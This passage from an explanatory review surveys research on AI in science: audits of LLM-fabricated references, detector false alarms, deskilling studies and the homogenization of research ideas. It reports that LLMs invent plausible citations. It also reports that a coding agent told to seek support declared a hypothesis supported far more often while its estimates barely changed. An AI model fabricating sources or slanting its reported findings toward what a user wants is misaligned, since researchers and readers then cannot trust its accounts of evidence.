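Experiments like this one are rare, but published papers show signs of unchecked AI output. LLMs sometimes invent references with plausible titles, authors and journals. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN, mostly social science and law) and a sample from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

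Their software looked up each reference's title in the large databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 per cent. An LLM then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly copied titles, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. The team searched for those titles in Google Scholar.

Some real references fail all these steps, because databases have gaps and software misreads bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't call each unmatched reference fake. They took the unmatched rate before ChatGPT as the normal level of error and counted only the excess above it:

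$$\text{estimated fabrication rate} = \text{unmatched rate now} - \text{unmatched rate before LLMs}$$

The unmatched rate was steady until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024. The table shows the excess in August 2025.

| Repository | Papers checked | Estimated fabrication rate | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
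| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked one paper in ten.

The timing suggests that LLMs are the main cause, and so does the higher rate of fabrication in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The affected papers also tended to come from researchers who had published much less before. Most of these papers had only a few unmatched references among many real ones, as one would expect if researchers took some of an LLM's suggestions without looking them up.

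In a second audit, published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and reported that 4,046 were fabricated. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), the audit found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

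Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but their estimates of the rate differ greatly. Topaz's figures imply about three fabricated references per thousand PubMed Central papers in 2025. In Zhao and colleagues' table, 0.27 per cent of references are fabricated, which implies about 140 per thousand papers, since the papers in their sample averaged 51 references.

Topaz's team probably missed many fabricated references. They checked only references that carried an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. According to Practical Neurology, they also estimated how many of their flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they had missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more real material that databases don't cover, such as blog posts and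 documentation for AI models. They used an LLM to filter these out, but it may have missed some.

### False alarms

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text copied from PDFs. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), finds 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14 per cent. The program used in the first audit had often copied stray text onto the end of a valid identifier, which made a working link look broken. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. It had also failed to extract any citations from the papers that contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

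Zhao and colleagues' method is less prone to this mistake, because subtracting the earlier rate removes any error that stays constant. But it can't identify which references are fake, so an editor who wants to check one manuscript needs another tool. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 with problems and 71 without. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 faulty references, but wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones.

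The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 fabricated references and wrongly flagged 36 real ones. If it did equally well on 10,000 arXiv references, of which 39 are fabricated, it would catch about 38 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms. Typical references may be easier to verify than those in the test, but a tool would have to be far more accurate than this before anyone could act on its flags without checking by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, manually checked 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated.

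Fabricated citations can also go unnoticed because they are mostly real. Nine of the 13 that İlter identified combined parts of genuine publications. One survey cited the paper on Scideator, the idea-generation tool that Radensky and colleagues built, but listed its authors as George Smith and Lisa Huang and named a journal that never published it. A search for the title would find a real paper. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

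### What a fake reference shows

A fabricated reference is good evidence that whoever added it didn't open the source and that nobody looked it up afterwards. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and that 85 per cent of those in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal version. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged had not been corrected.

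There are exceptions. Some authors may have read a real paper, then used an LLM that garbled the entry while tidying the bibliography. That could explain some of İlter's cases. Others may have invented references on purpose. Topaz's team lists paper mills, which sell fake papers, as one possible cause.

Counts of fabricated references show even less about how AI affects researchers' ideas. One fabricated reference might support a routine opening sentence in a study designed years before its authors used an LLM, while another might be the only support for the claim that nobody has tried a certain method, which justifies the whole study. An audit counts both equally. It also misses researchers who took a whole research question from a chatbot but checked every reference, and real papers cited for claims they don't support, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than fabricated references.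 To learn about ideas, someone would have to take a sample of fabricated references, read the sentences they support, and judge how much of each study depends on them.

### Does reliance weaken unaided ability?

People can catch an AI's mistakes only if they can still do some of the work themselves. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomized experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had the correct answers. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

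| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI who were bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. That rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (p = 0.019). The reading result has a p-value of 0.007. Both results are only suggestive by the strict standard,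 though they point in the same direction.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. But the two groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial with high-school students in which ordinary GPT-4 harmed later unaided work and a tutoring version partly prevented that harm.

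People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, but those with AI had missed the practice that the others got, and some had probably lost patience with working unaided. They also had no reason to persist, because wrong or skipped answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts a day or grows over years.

Evidence about longer use comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found at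 least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without the software (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study measured an outcome that matters to patients, but it is a before-and-after comparison. Differences between the patients in the two periods, the season, or some other change at the centres may have affected the result.

A later trial in Norway found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

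| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. That rules out a fall as large as the 31 per cent estimated in Poland, but not a smaller one. The trials also used different measures and schedules. In Norway the doctors stopped using the software altogether, while those in Poland did some examinations with it and some without.

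A small study of beginners had a more encouraging result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found better quality among those who had trained with AI. With only six people, though, one talented doctor could account for the difference.

Neither the 1,222 participants nor the 19 endoscopists were researchers forming ideas. Their tasks, solving fractions and spotting growths on a screen, had right answers. Scientists who let AI choose their research questions may lose a kind of judgement that neither study measured. The effect could be larger for this judgement, because it takes years of practice, or smaller, because scientists discuss their ideas with colleagues and have to defend them.

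The available evidence on research trainees is mostly testimony. In *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, the environmental researcher Yang Pingjian (阳平坚) says that some students stopped reading English-language papers carefully once they had AI, and that this badly harms their research ability. Yang also describes an AI summary that said China's carbon market was about to open, when it had opened in 2021. The members of the research group who read it didn't notice the error. Huang, Long and Pi's registered trial of economics students may eventually provide firmer evidence.

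### Will better models solve the problem?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, so some older error figures are nearly useless as forecasts. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which LLMs fabricated between 20 and 91 per cent of the references they suggested, depending on the model and the task. Tools that search a database before they answer do much better.

As AI tools make fewer errors, each remaining error may be harder to catch. If a tool invents one reference in five, a researcher who checks 20 of them has a 99 per cent chance of finding a fake, and will then check the rest. If it invents one in 250, the chance is about 8 per cent, so most researchers will find nothing wrong and reasonably conclude that they can stop checking. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtler. For example, Codex quoted the Spanish plume articles accurately but misjudged how fully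 most of them covered the subject.

A better model can still be safer overall when its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a weak tool invents 200 references in every thousand and its users catch 80 per cent of them, so 40 get through. A stronger tool invents four, and its users, now careless, catch only 10 per cent, so about 3.6 get through. The stronger tool is still about 11 times safer per reference. It loses that advantage only if people use it for about 11 times as many references, or rely on it for decisions where a mistake does much more harm. Growth in use can't be dismissed, since fabricated references kept increasing through August 2025 while models improved.

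It is plausible that scientists miss a larger share of an AI tool's errors when errors are rarer, but none of the trials with researchers described so far varied the error rate to test this. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that a good record made people more willing to side with an AI adviser. But their participants weren't scientists, and the adviser with the poor record was wrong half the time, far more often than any current research tool. A direct test would give researchers the same literature tool with planted errors, one in five for some and one in 200 for others, and measure the share each group caught.

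## Does reliance on AI narrow the range of questions science asks?

Researchers can check an AI suggestion for errors, but checking doesn't show them whether other laboratories received the same suggestion. If many laboratories pursue the same good idea, each may end up with a better project than it would have found alone, while the field as a whole studies a narrower range of questions. Randomized experiments have found this effect, called homogenization, in short stories. For science, the evidence comes mostly from studies of AI systems working alone and from publication records, and both are harder to interpret.

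### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported the best-known experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had help from AI.

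To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser used text embeddings, the lists of numbers representing meaning that Maier and colleagues also used. The usual way to compare two lists, $a$ and $b$, is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Suppose an embedding described a research idea with only two numbers, how much it concerns sleep and how much it concerns memory. Three researchers have ideas at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The similarity of the first two is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The other two pairs score 0.60 and 0.80, so the average is 0.79. If the third researcher takes an AI suggestion and moves to (4, 3), the new idea may well be better, but the average similarity rises to 0.97. Some studies report distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can interpret any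 single one.

Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Compared with writing alone | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI idea available | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five available | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" meant how well a story suited its readers and could become a book. The rise in similarity equals 9 to 11 per cent of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. People who did worst on a separate test of creativity gained most from the AI. Writers rated their own stories about the same in all three groups.

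Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. The dilemma may be weaker in science, because a scientist who picks the same project as a rival risks losing the credit for it. This risk gives scientists a reason to avoid popular suggestions, but it doesn't help them tell which suggestions are popular.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, although the AI in that study worked alone. GPT-4 and students each proposed products for college students costing under $50. Potential customers were more interested in buying the AI's products, which were about seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but the AI's ideas were more alike. Terwiesch and colleagues then pooled data from three earlier studies of AI and creativity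 and applied several measures of diversity. The AI's ideas were less diverse in all of them, with differences ranging from small to very large. Some of this is hard to avoid, since the AI's ideas all come from one model while the students' ideas come from many people.

### What AI systems propose on their own

Three studies from 2026 are more closely related to science, but they all measure what AI systems produce, not what researchers who use those systems go on to study.

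Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind, starting each idea from five related papers. They used a single prompt and four agent systems, each run on five LLMs. The agent systems can search for more papers and revise their ideas. Tang and Yang measured how far each idea was from its starting papers and how far apart the ideas in each area were. They compared the ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers, and with human papers from the same area.

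| Source of the ideas | Distance from starting papers | Distance from one another |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.410 | 0.599 |
| All AI ideas | 0.322 | 0.554 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 0.541 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| AI Scientist | 0.320 | 0.548 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| Single prompt | 0.265 | 0.546 |

Agent Laboratory is instructed to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before", and its ideas were nearly as far from the starting papers as human work was. But they were also the most similar to one another, so the system seems to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction each time. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, produced the narrowest set of ideas. The gap in the last column held in 11 of 12 broad fields, all but mathematics.

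The gap in distance from the starting papers is partly due to how the comparison was set up. A human paper counts as follow-on work if it cites any one of the five papers, even in passing, and it may cite fifty others on a different subject. The AI had to build on all five. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five papers and ask them for an idea.

In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many researchers ask the same system for ideas. They gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and had it write one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers got near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. Those four people were a small share of the 24, but probably half of the eight who worked on medical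 AI. The study didn't measure how often those eight would plan similar projects without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the overlap the model caused.

Agents that analyse data look less uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused a study in which 73 human teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex on the task 20 times each. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex fitted 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the teams' variety of methods and Claude Code exceeded it, with estimates broadly in line with the human ones. The number of models is a rough guide to variety, though, since Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of its runs.

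Everyone in that study answered the same question, so it can't show whether agents would ask varied questions. It also found a risk in having many results to choose from. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the estimates hardly changed.

Bao and colleagues' results point both ways, since reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as human ones but almost never predicted no effect.

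### The *Nature* study of publication records

The most prominent evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The study covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

To identify AI use, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, using mainly papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of those it classified. When checked against expert labels, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that were AI papers with the share of AI papers it flagged.

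"AI use" here means using AI as a research method. The most common methods were older ones, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that classify images. A biologist who asked ChatGPT for a research question and never mentioned it would be counted as not using AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss unmentioned uses, and call their analysis of the ChatGPT era preliminary.

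Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, converted them to embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and found how far the most distant paper lay from the average:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \,|p_i - c|, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

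Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. A single outlying paper can determine this measure, but the AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics. The extent was smaller for the AI papers in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues say in their abstract that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 per cent. However, they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Papers that share any one method, such as brain scanning, would probably cover fewer topics than all other papers combined. AI papers are also less than 1 per cent of the total. They narrow science only if scientists dropped other topics to write them, and the comparison doesn't test that.

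Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) reach a similar result in *When AI Meets Science*, using 227 million works from a wider set of fields. They had an LLM separate papers that used AI as a method from those that only discussed it, and found that the papers using AI were more concentrated in a few topics. This makes it less likely that Hao and colleagues' classifier produced the pattern, but their comparison has the same weakness.

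### Who uses AI, and on what?

Selection could explain both parts of the *Nature* result. Prolific scientists with large laboratories have more money, data and programmers, so they are more likely to try AI and would have published more than others even without it.

The way AI scientists are counted can add to the difference in productivity. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with two papers would have a 2 per cent chance of joining the AI group, and one with 50 papers would have a 39 per cent chance. The AI group would then be far more productive even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

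The topic also affects whether researchers use AI. Hao and colleagues examined why AI is more common in some topics and found that the amount of available data mattered, while funding and earlier impact hardly did. AI methods need large datasets, so AI papers cluster in topics that have them. This might still pull scientists away from questions with little data, as Hao and colleagues fear, but it has little to do with a chatbot suggesting the same idea to everyone.

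The productivity gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. This strengthens the case that AI contributes to the gap, but an early publication record doesn't show everything that leads someone to adopt AI, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause.

Studies of LLM use have the same problem. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used a detector to find abstracts that an LLM had probably helped write, and found that authors posted more preprints after their first flagged one. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) objected in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that dating adoption this way itself creates a rise. The month before an author's first flagged paper has no flagged papers, so it tends to have few papers of any kind. Even flags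 placed at random gave a similar rise.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi and colleagues assigned flags at random, at the same rate as the detector. The rise in productivity was still about 13 per cent larger with the detector's flags than with the random ones. They accept that the distortion is real and that adoption isn't random, and they don't claim that LLMs caused the increase.

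### Signs that science has not narrowed

If AI suggestions were making whole fields more alike, papers should have become more similar after 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.5 million full texts to measure how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers differed each year from 2015 to 2025. The difference barely changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, and that trend slowed slightly from about 2021.

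Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike at a faster rate after ChatGPT's release, but much of the similarity came from standard passages about licences, open data and each author's role, which journals had increasingly adopted. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to flat.

This measure is coarse, since two random papers from a large field have little in common anyway. It could miss a specialty of 200 people all turning to the same problem. Many studies that began with an AI suggestion also won't have been published by 2025.

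In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 per cent published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Papers also became more evenly spread over some 3,000 topics in the major fields, which suggests that scientists weren't all moving into the same areas.

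Authors whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing worked across the most fields. They had already done so before ChatGPT existed, so selection clearly explains some of the gap, though the gap widened afterwards. At face value, AI users work more narrowly than other scientists in Hao and colleagues' data, and more broadly in Zheng and colleagues'.

Some evidence also suggests that LLM users cite more varied sources. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, authors cited 11.9 per cent more books after they began using LLMs. The works they cited also had 4.3 per cent fewer citations on arXiv and 0.8 per cent fewer on bioRxiv, with no clear difference on SSRN. This counts against the worry that LLMs send everyone to the same well-known papers. It is weaker evidence about research questions, because an author can ask an LLM for references after choosing what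 to study. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on measures of novelty, depending on how they use it, but this is also an association in publication records.

The best counterexample involves AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which laboratories otherwise have to work out by slow experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second, but they found no such shift in early drug development so far. This design is stronger than comparing AI users with non-users, because scientists' choice to adopt AI matters less when the comparison is between proteins.

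AlphaFold supplied information where there had been little, whereas most of the methods in the *Nature* study need plenty of existing data. An AI tool can therefore push research towards neglected subjects or away from them. But AlphaFold doesn't suggest research questions, so its effects don't show how chatbots influence the questions researchers ask.

### Can varied prompts restore the range?

Doshi and Hauser's writers all got ideas from the same kind of prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that this made their stories similar, and extended the experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. They invented ten characters with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had an LLM write 30 plots as each character. The stories people wrote from these plots were about as diverse as those of people writing alone,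 and perhaps a little more diverse when the writers saw one plot.

The personas may not explain all of the added variety. Thirty plots from a prompt like the original had an average similarity of 90.99 out of 100, compared with 87.41 for plots by the same persona and 82.93 for plots by different personas. Nearly half of the drop in similarity therefore appeared even among plots by a single persona. Wan and Kalman had also switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and requested each persona's plots in one batch, where the model could avoid repeating itself. Both changes could have added variety.

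Terwiesch and colleagues tested other ways to increase the variety of AI-generated product ideas. Newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, but less varied ideas than people did. Variety also increased when the researchers combined ideas from several companies' models, asked a model to reason in steps, or assigned it random personas or design constraints. Having people identify the needs and the AI propose the solutions worked particularly well. When the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they covered almost as wide a range as the human ideas, but still missed some human ideas.

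A scientist can use several of these methods alone, but can't see what ideas others are getting from the same model. Xu and colleagues' software coordinates suggestions across researchers. It writes several research directions for each person, scores how well they fit, and picks a set with few near-duplicates. In a test with 95 AI researchers, picking each person's best-fitting direction gave an average similarity of 0.663 between a direction and its closest match. Coordinating the picks lowered this to 0.608 with almost no loss of fit. An LLM scored the fit, so the researchers may have disagreed with its scores. A university or funder could run such a shared system, but only for people willing to use it.

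### What would a direct test need?

A direct test would randomly assign researchers to use AI for ideas or to work without it, and follow both groups to their published papers. No published study has done this. The arXiv trial by Wang and colleagues came closest, but they didn't analyse the topics of the authors' later papers.

Diversity is measured across a group's ideas, so a trial with one AI group and one control group would yield only two figures to compare, however many people took part. A better trial would cover perhaps 40 narrow specialties, assign half of the laboratories in each to use AI, and compare the spread of questions between the two halves, which would give 40 comparisons. Because laboratories in a specialty read one another's work, some AI suggestions would reach the control group and make the effect look smaller.

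The researchers would have to record their plans at the start and list the projects they abandoned, because published papers alone wouldn't separate AI's effect on ideas from its effect on which projects get finished. They should also describe every project in the same format, so that the embeddings don't reflect each laboratory's writing style. Experts who didn't know which laboratories had used AI could judge which projects addressed the same question. The trial would have to run for several years. Narrowing might appear first among junior researchers, if they do take up AI feedback more readily, as the arXiv trial tentatively suggests.

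Few scientists would now agree to give up AI for that long. A more practical trial would let everyone use it but vary the help they get. Some laboratories could receive ordinary suggestions, others deliberately varied ones, and the rest only questions. A cheaper first step would be to compare the range of topics in later papers by winners and losers of OpenAI's ChatGPT lottery.
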